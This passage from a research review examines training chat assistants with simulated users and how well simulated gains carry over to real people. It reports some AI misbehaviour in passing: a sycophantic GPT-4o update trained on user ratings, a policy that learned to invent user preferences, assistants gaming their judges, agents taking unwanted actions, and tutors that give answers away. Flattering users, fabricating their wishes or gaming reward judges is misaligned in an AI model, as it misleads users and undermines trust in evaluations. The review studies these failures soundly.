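A developer could discard invalid conversations before computing rewards. If 46% are valid, this means generating about two conversations for each one kept, and if 13% are valid, nearly eight. But the filter would also remove some realistic behaviour, since about 20% of the real conversations failed the same test. A policy trained only on valid conversations would get little practice with people who forget a requirement or give up. It might be better to keep the invalid conversations and score the policy only on what the user actually asked for, though a judge would then have to work out what the user had asked for.

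### The limits of conversation logs

A fine-tuned simulator also reflects the people and assistants in its training data. WildChat was first released in 2024, so its users were reacting to the ChatGPT of that year or earlier. A simulator trained on it reproduces complaints about that system's mistakes, but may not reproduce how people respond to the subtler errors of a current model. Those users also didn't work with tools or shared files. In the WildChat data used by Naous and colleagues, people criticised about 14% of the replies they followed up, whereas the researchers cite a study of coding agents in which users pushed back 44% of the time. The two studies counted different things, but a simulator trained on chat probably pushes back too rarely for agent work.

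Cleaning the data narrows it further. For UserLM-2.0, removing duplicates, conversations with only one user message and other unsuitable material reduced 3.2 million conversations to about 199,000. The simulator therefore has no examples of users who left after the first reply, whether satisfied or fed up, even though this is one of the behaviours a policy deciding whether to ask a question most needs to learn about.

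Newer and broader logs would help, but they contain private information, which a fine-tuned model can repeat word for word. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that imitating individuals also risks impersonation. Their results suggest that giving the simulator a short description of a person's traits instead of past messages could reduce this risk. The judge rated the resulting replies about as human, though it still needed the real messages during training.

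## Whether a more realistic simulator trains a better policy

Fine-tuning a simulated user takes large numbers of real conversations, many of them private. When the simulator is meant for training, the effort is justified only if the resulting policy does better with people. To find out, researchers have to train several policies that differ only in the simulator used to train them, and few have done so.

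### Four simulators and one training recipe

Suh and colleagues published the most complete experiment of this kind in May 2026. They made four user simulators from Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. Three role-played users, and they fine-tuned the fourth on user messages from WildChat. The simplest role-player wrote all the user messages in a conversation. The other three simulators took over after a real opening message from WildChat. One of these, a role-player, also followed a randomly drawn persona, such as an impatient user or a careless typist.

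They then used GRPO to train a separate copy of a small assistant, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, with each simulator. Each copy trained for about 300 steps and 100,000 conversations, with the same judges and scoring rules. Every rollout in a GRPO group had the same persona, so that none could get a high advantage just because its user was easy.

### What people preferred

The human study included only three assistants: the untrained one, the one trained with the simplest role-player, and the one trained with the fine-tuned simulator. The researchers randomly assigned each of the 283 participants a type of writing, such as a blog post or a personal statement. Participants picked a topic from a list and saw replies from two assistants side by side for at least five turns. At each turn they chose the reply they preferred, and the conversation continued from it.

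| Comparison | Choices won by the first assistant | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Role-playing simulator against no training | 50.6% | 46.5% to 54.9% |
| Fine-tuned simulator against no training | 58.1% | 54.3% to 61.8% |
| Fine-tuned simulator against role-playing simulator | 57.3% | 53.4% to 61.1% |

Participants detected no improvement from training with the role-player, although the interval is consistent with a gain of a few points. The fine-tuned simulator's advantage is modest but unlikely to be due to the choice of participants. It could be partly due to chance in training, because each simulator was used for only one training run per assistant size.

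The human study also doesn't isolate the effect of fine-tuning. The simplest role-player generated its own opening messages, while the fine-tuned simulator used real ones. Some of the 57.3% may be due to the openings, which a developer can copy from a log without fine-tuning. A human study with the second role-player would have separated the two effects.

Both assistants also continued from whichever reply the participant preferred, so neither held a conversation of its own, and nobody compared finished texts. An assistant that asked a useful question got credit only if the participant immediately preferred the question to a draft. The study therefore provides little evidence about the ability that whole-conversation training is supposed to teach. Participants commented mostly on the writing. They often described replies from the assistant trained with the fine-tuned simulator as natural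 and attentive to context but sometimes too long, and replies from the one trained with the role-player as polished but stiff and full of bullet points.

### Results on WildBench

Suh and colleagues compared all the assistants on WildBench, a set of 1,024 difficult conversations from WildChat. The assistant writes the final reply in each conversation, and three models that had not supplied the training reward judge it against about 11 requirements. The last row of the table shows results for an assistant that the researchers trained without a simulator, by scoring single replies to real WildChat conversations.

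| Training | Requirements met | Wins against the untrained assistant |
|---|---|---|
| None | 51.1% | |
| Role-play | 53.6% | 55.4% |
| Role-play, real openings | 56.6% | 59.9% |
| Role-play, real openings and personas | 57.7% | 61.3% |
| Fine-tuned simulator | 61.5% | 68.4% |
| Single replies, no simulator | 61.0% | 67.9% |

The four simulators ranked in the same order when the researchers repeated the experiment with an assistant half the size, so the ranking is less likely to be the result of a lucky training run. The fine-tuned simulator also beat the best role-player in 58.5% of direct comparisons.

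The more realistic simulator's advantage over the simplest role-player was largest in creative writing (12.9 percentage points more requirements met), role play and editing. The difference was not statistically significant in mathematics and coding. Training with this simulator made the assistant more specific, clearer and more culturally sensitive, but no better at calculation or writing correct code. The human study used only writing tasks, where the simulator probably matters most, so its results may overstate the benefit for technical work.

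WildBench favours some of these assistants because the fine-tuned simulator learned from WildChat, and WildBench is a held-out part of the same collection. The assistants' ranking roughly follows how much WildChat text their training included. The simplest role-player supplied none, the next two supplied real opening messages, and the fine-tuned simulator added imitations of later messages. An assistant could therefore score well by becoming familiar with how WildChat's users write. This can't explain the results of the human study, whose participants came from a recruitment site and picked their topics from a prepared list, but it may explain why the fine-tuned simulator's advantage over the role-player was larger on WildBench (63.9%) than with people (57.3%).

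### When no simulator is better than a poor one

The assistant trained without a simulator, on single replies to real conversations, matched the best simulator-trained assistant on WildBench and beat all three trained with role-players. Anyone who has enough real conversations to fine-tune a simulator could train an assistant on them directly instead. However, WildBench suits this method unusually well, because it also tests single replies to fixed conversations. When simulated users held whole conversations with the assistants, the one trained with the fine-tuned simulator scored 0.9 to 2.2 points higher out of 100 than the one trained on single replies. The human study didn't include the latter, so it is unclear whether people would notice the difference.

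Wang and colleagues found a similar pattern with the document-editing and mathematics assistants described earlier. The average of the editing score and the percentage of mathematics problems solved was 57.3 without training and 57.7 after training with a prompted simulator. It was 59.4 after training on fixed conversations and about 63 after training with the fine-tuned simulator. The same language model wrote the messages used to fine-tune the simulator and played the user in the test, so these results are about matching the test user rather than people. Still, both studies suggest that training with a role-playing simulator can be worse than training without one.

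Wang and colleagues also give a theoretical argument against fixed conversations. A policy trained on them continues from another assistant's replies, so it never has to recover from its own mistakes. Let εₜ be the average difference between the policy's replies and the recorded assistant's replies at turn t, measured by summing the absolute differences in probability. For H turns, numbered from 0, with rewards of at most R per turn, they prove that

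|J_policy − J_recorded| ≤ R · Σ (H − t) · εₜ

If ε is the same at every turn, five turns give a limit of 15Rε. This bounds the difference in return between two assistants, so it limits how much better the new policy can be as well as how much worse. It therefore doesn't show that training on fixed conversations fails.

### Larger simulators

Suh and colleagues next changed the size of the simulators. Assistants trained with fine-tuned simulators of 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters met 60.7%, 61.5% and 64.8% of WildBench's requirements, respectively. For role-playing with personas, they switched to the newer Qwen3 models. Assistants trained with these simulators met 57.5% of the requirements when the simulator had 14 billion parameters and 59.2% when it had 32 billion, compared with 57.7% for the original simulator.

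Increasing a simulator's size appears to help both fine-tuned and role-playing simulators train better assistants, and to help the fine-tuned kind more. The paper concludes that scaling helps only fine-tuned simulators, but the assistant trained with the larger Qwen3 role-player beat the one trained with the smaller in 53.3% of comparisons, with a margin of error of 2.7 points, which just excludes a tie. For fine-tuned simulators, the same increase in size gave a win rate of 56.8%. Even so, the assistant trained with the 14-billion-parameter fine-tuned simulator beat the one trained with the 32-billion-parameter role-player in 57.4% of comparisons.

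Perplexity, the usual measure of how closely a simulator matches real messages, didn't predict these gains well. Increasing the fine-tuned simulator from 7 to 14 billion parameters lowered its perplexity from 4.85 to 4.22 but barely changed the assistant. The next increase in size lowered perplexity only to 4.01, yet the assistant improved much more.

### Can another simulator stand in for people?

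Human studies are slow and expensive, so a developer would like to test a policy with a different simulator instead. Suh and colleagues paired every assistant with every simulator. They also added a fifth simulator, which they fine-tuned on later WildChat conversations with newer assistants and used only for testing. Scores are out of 100:

| User in the test | No training | Role-play | Role-play, real openings | Role-play, openings and personas | Fine-tuned simulator |
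|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Role-play | 68.5 | 88.5 | 87.6 | 87.6 | 88.7 |
| Role-play, real openings | 63.3 | 82.9 | 86.8 | 86.3 | 87.5 |
| Role-play, openings and personas | 63.1 | 79.8 | 82.0 | 83.8 | 84.8 |
| Fine-tuned | 60.9 | 72.9 | 78.2 | 80.3 | 82.5 |
| Fine-tuned on later conversations | 61.1 | 73.0 | 74.7 | 76.8 | 82.8 |

The assistant trained with the simplest role-playing simulator scored 88.5 with that simulator and 72.9 with the fine-tuned one. About half of this drop is unrelated to its training, because the untrained assistant also scored 7.6 points lower with the fine-tuned simulator. The trained assistant's gain over the untrained one was 20 points with the role-playing simulator and 12 with the fine-tuned one. The assistant trained with the fine-tuned simulator gained at least 20 points with every simulator.

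With the fine-tuned user, the difference also grew during a conversation. Every assistant did worse in later turns, but the one trained on role-play with real openings declined faster than the one trained with the fine-tuned simulator. With a role-playing user, the difference stayed roughly constant.

With the simplest role-player as the test user, the two trained assistants score almost the same in the table (88.5 and 88.7), although people in the human study clearly preferred the second. A developer using only that test would have seen no reason to fine-tune a simulator. With either fine-tuned test user, the second assistant scores nearly 10 points higher, as in the human study's ordering.

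But with the fine-tuned users, the role-play-trained assistant also scored 12 points higher than the assistant without training, while people noticed no improvement. This may be because the scores in this test come from the same two judges as the training reward. The assistants may have learned what those judges score highly, and changing the simulated user doesn't correct for that. On WildBench, with different judges, the improvement was small (55.4%). The two tests also differ in their tasks, since the human study covered only writing.

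Failing with a fine-tuned test user is therefore a good reason to reject a policy, but passing is weak evidence that people will like it. Even this conclusion is based on only three assistants and one kind of task. To establish how well simulated tests predict human preferences, researchers would need to test perhaps a dozen policies, trained in different ways, with both simulators and people. WildBench scores closely match people's votes across many models, but those models vary widely in ability, so this doesn't establish that the benchmark can rank models of similar ability.

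### Results with MIMESIS and other simulators

Phan and colleagues trained a Qwen3-8B agent with GRPO for 100 steps, once with GPT-5.5 as the user and once with MIMESIS, their 9-billion-parameter simulator. They then tested both agents with nine other simulators, but no human users. The agent trained with MIMESIS scored higher with all nine, with a mean of 29.54 compared with 26.10 for the agent trained with GPT-5.5.

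All nine results compare the same two agents, so they aren't independent. One lucky training run could have produced all of them, and the paper reports no variation between runs. But the gain didn't depend on a particular kind of test user. It averaged 3.4 points both with the five general-purpose models and with the four purpose-built simulators.

The environments differ much more. Averaging the published scores over the test users, without Claude Opus 5 in PersuadeGym because it refused the role, gives:

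| Environment | No training | Trained with GPT-5.5 | Trained with MIMESIS |
|---|---|---|---|
| TravelGym | 6.4 | 13.3 | 13.8 |
| TurtleGym | 18.2 | 26.8 | 26.8 |
| FunctionGym | 1.0 | 6.3 | 20.5 |
| TauGym | 2.4 | 14.1 | 15.6 |
| PersuadeGym | 44.0 | 34.6 | 43.7 |
| IntentionGym (not used in training) | 174.6 | 164.9 | 192.9 |
| TelepathyGym (not used in training) | 39.0 | 56.9 | 57.5 |
| SearchGym (not used in training) | 32.6 | 46.2 | 49.4 |

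The choice of simulator made almost no difference in TravelGym, TurtleGym and TelepathyGym. It made a large difference in FunctionGym, but the paper doesn't explain why. In PersuadeGym, training with GPT-5.5 made the agent worse at persuading unfamiliar users, while training with MIMESIS left it about as good as before.

The IntentionGym result is the most relevant to realism, because the tasks there depend on finding out what a user has left unsaid. Compared with the untrained agent, the agent trained with GPT-5.5 as the simulated user did worse with seven of the nine test users, while the one trained with MIMESIS did better with eight. GPT-5.5 may state its needs too readily for an agent to learn to ask, which would explain the difference, but no one has checked the training conversations for this.

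The learning method can matter as much as the simulator. An agent trained against MIMESIS with InfoPO, which rewards informative questions, scored only about half a point higher than the one trained against GPT-5.5 with ordinary GRPO.

In UserRL, Qian and colleagues found that agents trained better with GPT-4o as the simulated user than with the smaller Qwen3-32B. A stronger user model may matter more in UserRL's tasks than in open-ended chat because the simulated user has to apply the rules of a game or a booking correctly. Chopra and colleagues searched for personas that resemble real users, and Phan and colleagues report that training on the resulting conversations made agents more robust. But the search rewarded both human-likeness and coverage of different users, so this result doesn't show which of them helped.

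### Realism, diversity or difficulty

More realistic simulators are usually also more varied and harder to satisfy, so an improvement in the policy could come from realism, variety or difficulty. A developer could add variety or difficulty without using real conversations.

The results of Suh and colleagues fit the idea that harder simulators train better assistants. The untrained assistant's score with each simulator is a rough measure of how easy that simulator is to please. From the simplest role-player to the fine-tuned simulator, the scores are 68.5, 63.3, 63.1 and 60.9, and each simulator trained a better assistant than the one before it. The size of the improvement matches the change in difficulty less closely. Adding real openings made the user 5.2 points harder and raised the WildBench score by 3.0 points. Replacing the persona-based role-player with the fine-tuned simulator made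 the user only 2.2 points harder but raised the score by 3.8.

Other experiments suggest that difficulty alone isn't enough. When Bao and colleagues deleted sentences from the user's messages, the task became harder, but the trained policies were no better at handling incomplete messages. MIMESIS is probably harder than GPT-5.5 as well as more realistic, since a fixed agent succeeds far more often with GPT-5.5 than with people. Phan and colleagues made versions of MIMESIS with and without training in 13 difficult behaviours, which would be ideal for testing the effect of difficulty, but they compared those versions only on realism and didn't train agents with them.

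The evidence on diversity is mixed. An assistant trained with personas added to the role-player won 51.0% of WildBench comparisons against the one trained without them, and the smaller assistant won 52.2%. Both results are within the margin of error. However, the personas raised scores by about 2 points with both fine-tuned test users. In LOGIGEN's experiment, described earlier, sampling the simulator's replies more randomly seemed to prevent overfitting. A handful of handwritten personas may add too little variety to show the effect of diversity.

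Realism is hard to test separately because it covers many properties. Suh and colleagues compared their simulators with real users on nine measures. Ranking the simulators by message length, closeness in meaning to the real next message, or knowing when to end the conversation gave roughly the same order as ranking the assistants trained with them by their results. Ranking by capitalisation or word length did not. With so few simulators and nine measures, some of the rankings would match by chance. The simulators differed most in ending the conversation, which the role-players almost never did, so assistants trained with the other simulators may also have benefited from practising on conversations of a more natural length.

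The experiments support the conclusion that, for open-ended chat, a simulator fine-tuned on real messages trains a better small assistant than a prompted simulator does. They don't show that realism is the reason, or that the result holds for large assistants or for agents that use tools. Suh and colleagues acknowledge that a simulator fine-tuned on chat would probably struggle with the long instructions that a simulated customer has to follow in TAU-Bench.

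### An experiment that would separate them

A factorial experiment could vary all three properties independently. It would need eight training conditions, one for each combination of simulator type (role-playing or fine-tuned), range of users (narrow or wide) and conversation difficulty (easy or hard).

Researchers could draw every simulated user from one behavioural type for the narrow range, and from many types for the wide range. Role-players could get their variety from arbitrary instructions about length, tone and patience, with no attempt to match real people. To control difficulty, researchers could choose tasks so that the untrained assistant has the same average score with both kinds of simulator. Every condition would use real opening messages from a collection other than WildChat and the same distribution of conversation lengths, which would remove the differences in openings and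 stopping that complicate the existing results.

The cost would be within reach of a university group. Suh and colleagues report about 600 GPU-hours per training run, so three runs in each of the eight conditions would take 14,400, compared with about 11,000 for their whole project. Their human comparisons had a standard error of about 1.9 percentage points, with at least 90 participants each. If 90 people compared the assistants from each condition with the untrained one, testing the effect of realism would mean comparing the average of four conditions with the average of the other four. The standard error of that difference would be

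1.9 × √(1/4 + 1/4) ≈ 1.3 points

before allowing for differences between training runs. With 720 participants, the experiment would have about an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 3.8 points. The same participants would also provide the tests of diversity and difficulty.

Real conversations would be worth collecting for their realism if fine-tuned simulators still trained better assistants when range and difficulty were equal. If not, developers could write harder and more varied prompts instead.

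## How policies trained in simulation fare with real people

Researchers who test a simulator-trained policy with people may measure which of two replies people prefer, how satisfied they are, how long the task takes, or whether it succeeds. A policy can do well on one of these measures and badly on another.

### Ratings and time in CollabLLM's trial

Wu and colleagues trained CollabLLM to produce replies that led to good results in simulated continuations of the conversation. They tested it with 201 workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Each worker wrote a blog post, a piece of fiction or a personal statement with an anonymous assistant, which was either CollabLLM, the Llama model it was trained from, or that Llama model prompted to ask questions. The workers made notes on their topic, held at least eight exchanges with the assistant, and rated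 the finished document from 1 to 10.

Among CollabLLM's users, 56.9% gave their document a score of 9 or more, compared with 39.3% of the original model's users. This difference of 17.6 percentage points matches the 17.6% increase in "user satisfaction" in the paper's abstract, so the abstract's figure probably describes how highly people rated their own documents. Independent readers might have rated them differently.

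The percentages are consistent with top marks from 33 of 58 CollabLLM users and 24 of 61 users of the original model. With such small groups, the 95% interval for the difference runs from about zero to 35 points. The result for engagement is somewhat firmer. Among CollabLLM's users, 63.8% found it highly engaging, compared with 42.6% for the original model, and the interval for that difference runs from about 4 to 39 points.

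CollabLLM's users also spent 10.4% less time than the original model's users and 15.6% less than users of the model prompted to ask questions. The second comparison is more interesting because both assistants asked questions. One participant complained that the prompted model asked the same questions over and over, so training seems to have improved CollabLLM's choice of questions. That choice was still imperfect, since one CollabLLM user complained of having to repeat information.

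### Five students and two guessing games

Qian and colleagues tested their UserRL policies on two games with five computer science PhD students, who took part without pay. The students played the user, a role GPT-4o had filled in the earlier tests. In one game, the policy has to work out what the player is thinking of, and in the other it has to uncover the twist behind a strange story.

Both policies did better with people than with simulated users. In the first game, both got 32 of 41 answers right with the students, but with GPT-4o the 4-billion-parameter policy got 25 and the 8-billion-parameter policy got 23. In the story game, the smaller policy's score rose from 0.18 to 0.30 with people.

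This may be because the students gave hints. In the conversation logs, GPT-4o mostly answered "yes", "no" or "maybe", while the students treated the game as a joint effort and said, for example, that an event had happened in the past "but not that far". The researchers had told them not to reveal the answers, and they didn't, but their hints made the game easier.

No untrained model played with the students, so the test can't measure how much training contributed. With GPT-4o as the player, training had raised the smaller model's score from 20 answers to 25. Replacing GPT-4o with people added seven more, but an untrained model might have gained just as much from the hints.

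### Better results from fewer questions

In *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction*, Pranav, Cherep and colleagues (2026) ran a preregistered trial that included the untrained model. Their assistant, based on Qwen3-8B, asks what a user wants in a picture before writing the description for an image generator.

Each training task starts with a very detailed caption. One language model splits the caption into separate details. Another hides some of them and turns the rest into a short request, such as a picture of a family having breakfast. A simulated user with the full caption answers only what the assistant asks, and may run out of patience. A judge then checks the assistant's final description for the hidden details:

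reward = weight of the hidden details recovered / weight of all the hidden details

If the request leaves out four equally important details and the assistant recovers two, the reward is 0.5. The number of hidden details varies, so the assistant can't learn to ask a fixed number of questions.

In the trial, 76 people held 456 sessions in which they tried to reproduce a reference image. They wrote their own requests and decided when to stop answering. With the trained assistant, the images matched the references significantly better and the sessions took less time. People answered an average of 2.81 questions from the trained assistant, compared with 4.90 from the untrained model.

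An assistant can often get a better result by asking more questions, so an improvement with fewer questions is good evidence that it learned to ask better ones. But the reference image gave participants a complete goal from the start, much like the caption in training, so the trial doesn't show how the assistant would do with people who work out what they want along the way.

Pranav and colleagues also criticise UserRL's human test for its five participants and for a protocol that made leaks possible.

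### Task success in customer service

*Beyond Cooperative Simulators* includes a trial of customer-service agents that tests simulated training data rather than reinforcement learning. The researchers fine-tuned two copies of Gemma 4, a 31-billion-parameter Google model, to imitate successful simulated conversations. One copy learned only from conversations with the default simulated user, and the other from a mixture that included users with the personas found by automatic search.

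In a double-blind trial, 36 people held 239 chats with the two agents about 30 retail and airline tasks:

| Outcome | Default simulator | With personas |
|---|---|---|
| Task succeeded | 29.5% | 36.4% |
| Participant thought the task was complete | 56.0% | 62.6% |
| Agent took unwanted actions | 18.6% | 10.2% |
| Turns per chat | 13.5 | 15.2 |

The paper reports a 23% gain in success, which is a relative increase equal to 6.9 percentage points. If each agent had about half the chats, the 95% interval for the difference is about −5 to 19 points. Accounting for several chats by the same person would widen it.

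The researchers also compared the agents task by task and found that the personas doubled the odds of success (odds ratio 2.06). The overall percentages give a ratio of only 1.37. Adjusting for the tasks is reasonable if one agent happened to get harder ones, but such a large change is another reason to treat the estimate with caution.

With both agents, participants believed they had succeeded far more often than they passed the task check. Some of the gap may come from an overly strict check, as in the trial by Zhou and colleagues. Still, a developer who measured only participants' impressions would have concluded that both agents completed most of their tasks.

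As each chat progressed, a language model updated cards suggesting what the participant might say next. Participants could ignore the cards, but some of their behaviour may reflect the model's simulation of a customer.

### Tutors and medical consultations

A tutor can satisfy a student, or get a problem solved, without teaching anything. The survey *Do LLM Tutors Actually Teach?* (2026) therefore ranks evidence from the quality of single replies, at the lowest level, to what students learn and whether they can apply it elsewhere. It notes that tutors tuned to give direct answers can score well on task success but badly on teaching.

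Several groups, including Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues (2025), have trained tutors using language models prompted to play students. *Simulated Students in Tutoring Dialogues* (2026) points out that the reliability of such tutors is hard to judge unless someone has checked the simulated students.

*StudentSim* (2026) trains the simulated student on data from real learners and then uses it to reward a tutor:

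reward = score of the student's revised answer − score of the previous answer

The tutor's reward is the improvement in the simulated student's answer score, so raising a score from 0.4 to 0.7 earns 0.3. The student might improve its answer by copying a solution that the tutor gave away, and this formula alone would reward that as much as learning. Expert raters judged the resulting tutor more accurate and more personalised than one trained with a prompted student. Their opinion is better evidence than another simulated score, but it is still fairly weak evidence of how the tutor would fare with real students.

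The LearnLM Team at Google and the education company Eedi measured learning in a trial with 165 students at five UK secondary schools, reported in *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025). Students who had help from LearnLM, a Google model fine-tuned for teaching, solved 66.2% of new problems on later topics, compared with 60.7% for those who had only human tutors. The trial doesn't show whether training on simulated students works, because it didn't compare versions of the model that differed only in that training.

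AMIE, a Google system that interviews patients and suggests diagnoses, learned partly from simulated consultations in which a language model played both doctor and patient. *Towards conversational diagnostic artificial intelligence* (Tu, Schaekermann and colleagues, 2025) compared it with 20 primary care physicians in text-based consultations with patient actors, covering 159 scenarios. AMIE's diagnoses were more accurate than the physicians', and specialist physicians rated it higher on 30 of 32 criteria.

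The AMIE trial shows that a system trained partly in simulation can do well with people, but not how much the simulated consultations contributed. The patient actors also resembled simulated users in that both follow a prepared case. Most of the physicians were not used to working by text chat, which probably favoured AMIE.

### Simulated gains and human gains

Some studies made the same comparison with both simulated users and people. The table includes two studies described earlier, one of which tested charity appeals.

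| Comparison | With simulated users | With people |
|---|---|---|
| CollabLLM against the original Llama | Similarity to the target document rose from 32.2 to 36.8 | Documents rated 9 or more rose from 39.3% to 56.9% |
| Customer-service agent trained with personas against one trained without | Success rose by 17% (retail) and 8% (retail and airline), in relative terms | Success rose by 23%, in relative terms |
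| Suh and colleagues: assistant trained with a role-playing simulator against the untrained one | Score rose from 68.5 to 88.5 | Won 50.6% of choices |
| Suh and colleagues: assistant trained with a fine-tuned simulator against the untrained one | Score rose from 60.9 to 82.5 | Won 58.1% of choices |
| Hong, Lin and colleagues: RL on regenerated dialogues against RL on dialogues written from scratch | Donations rose from $0.64 to $0.85 | Donations rose from $0.52 to $0.57 |

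Averaging these results into a single rate of transfer would be wrong. Only the customer-service and charity studies measured the same kind of outcome in simulation and with people. The gain with people was larger than the simulated gain in customer service, but only about a quarter of the simulated gain in the charity task. The human estimates in both studies are too imprecise to tell whether the difference between the studies is real.

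In the two most informative results, from Suh and colleagues, each assistant gained at least 20 points with the simulator used to train it, but people noticed an improvement in only one. A large gain with the training simulator is therefore poor evidence of a gain with people.

### What a short paid study can detect

Suppose people really do prefer a new policy's replies 55% of the time. A study needs enough comparisons to distinguish that from 50%. With the usual 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detecting the difference, the number is approximately

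n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × 0.5 × 0.5 / 0.05² = 784

The 1.96 comes from the significance level and the 0.84 from the 80% chance of detection, called the study's *power*. The 0.5 × 0.5 is the variance of a choice between two equally popular replies, and 0.05 is the difference to detect.

The formula is for independent comparisons, but one person's five choices in a conversation are likely to be correlated, because someone who likes the first reply's style will probably like it again. If m choices come from each conversation and their correlation is ρ, the required number of choices is multiplied by 1 + (m − 1)ρ. With five choices and a correlation of 0.2, this factor is 1.8, so the study needs about 1,410 choices from 282 conversations.

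Comparing separate groups takes even more people. With 60 people per group, about as many as in the CollabLLM comparison, a study has 80% power only if the true difference is at least about 26 percentage points. To detect the 6.9-point gain in customer service reliably, researchers would need about 720 independent chats with each agent, six times as many as they had. When a small study does find a statistically significant gain, the estimate is likely to be too high, because only an unusually large result could have reached significance.

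Recruiting more participants would not solve the problem of who takes part. *Is That Clear?* (2026), a study of the effects of clarifying questions, is a good example. It recruited people who had completed at least 200 studies on the research platform Prolific and had an approval rate above 99%. Half of the 180 participants used generative AI every day, and 143 said they always or often compared options and checked details when working with it. They earned £3 for a study that typically took 17 minutes, plus a small bonus for careful answers.

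Paid participants probably answer questions that a hurried customer would ignore, so a paid study can easily overestimate the share of customers who would answer. In the travel example, asking about the budget is worthwhile only if that share is above 37%. CollabLLM's trial could hardly have measured it, because participants had to complete eight exchanges. An assistant could have earned good ratings in that trial even if its questions would make many ordinary users leave.

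Short studies are also likely to miss harm to a minority. If 2% of users respond to manipulation, a group of 58 will contain about one of them. That person may rate the conversation highly even after getting bad advice, and the study ends before the consequences appear.

### Learning from real conversations instead

Developers can avoid the simulator by training on real conversations, either from stored logs or from live use. Suh and colleagues trained an assistant on stored conversations, and it did well at single replies but less well in whole conversations. Logged users were also responding to an older assistant than the one being trained.

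Live learning shows how people respond to the current policy, but it is expensive if people have to be paid. Wu and colleagues paid $10 per conversation, which took 28.4 minutes on average. At those rates, the 100,000 conversations that Suh and colleagues used to train each assistant would cost $1 million and take about 47,000 hours of people's time.

A company with a popular product already has conversations with real users, though it still needs their consent to use them. Wu and colleagues asked participants to agree that their writing could become public and told them to leave out personal details. Someone writing a personal statement could invent a character instead, but people who want help with their own debts or health can't. Their conversations are among those a developer would most like to learn from.

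GRPO also doesn't suit training with real users, because it compares several attempts at the same conversation, and a person can't repeat a conversation eight times without remembering the earlier attempts. A developer would have to use a method that learns from separately rated conversations, such as the one Williams and colleagues used in their manipulation experiments.

The most meaningful rewards also arrive late. A traveller learns whether an itinerary was good only after the trip, and the policy may have changed many times by then. An immediate rating avoids the delay but can encourage flattery.

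A policy that learns by trial and error on real users will expose some of them to its mistakes. This happened briefly to ChatGPT users in 2025, when OpenAI released a sycophantic GPT-4o update that it had trained partly on user ratings.

Training in simulation first would reduce this exposure, because the policy could lose many of its worst habits before real people used it. But simulation could also teach it new ones. In the study by Bose and colleagues, a policy learned to begin with "You mentioned" and invent the user's preferences. Such a policy would keep doing this with real users until they had objected often enough to change it.
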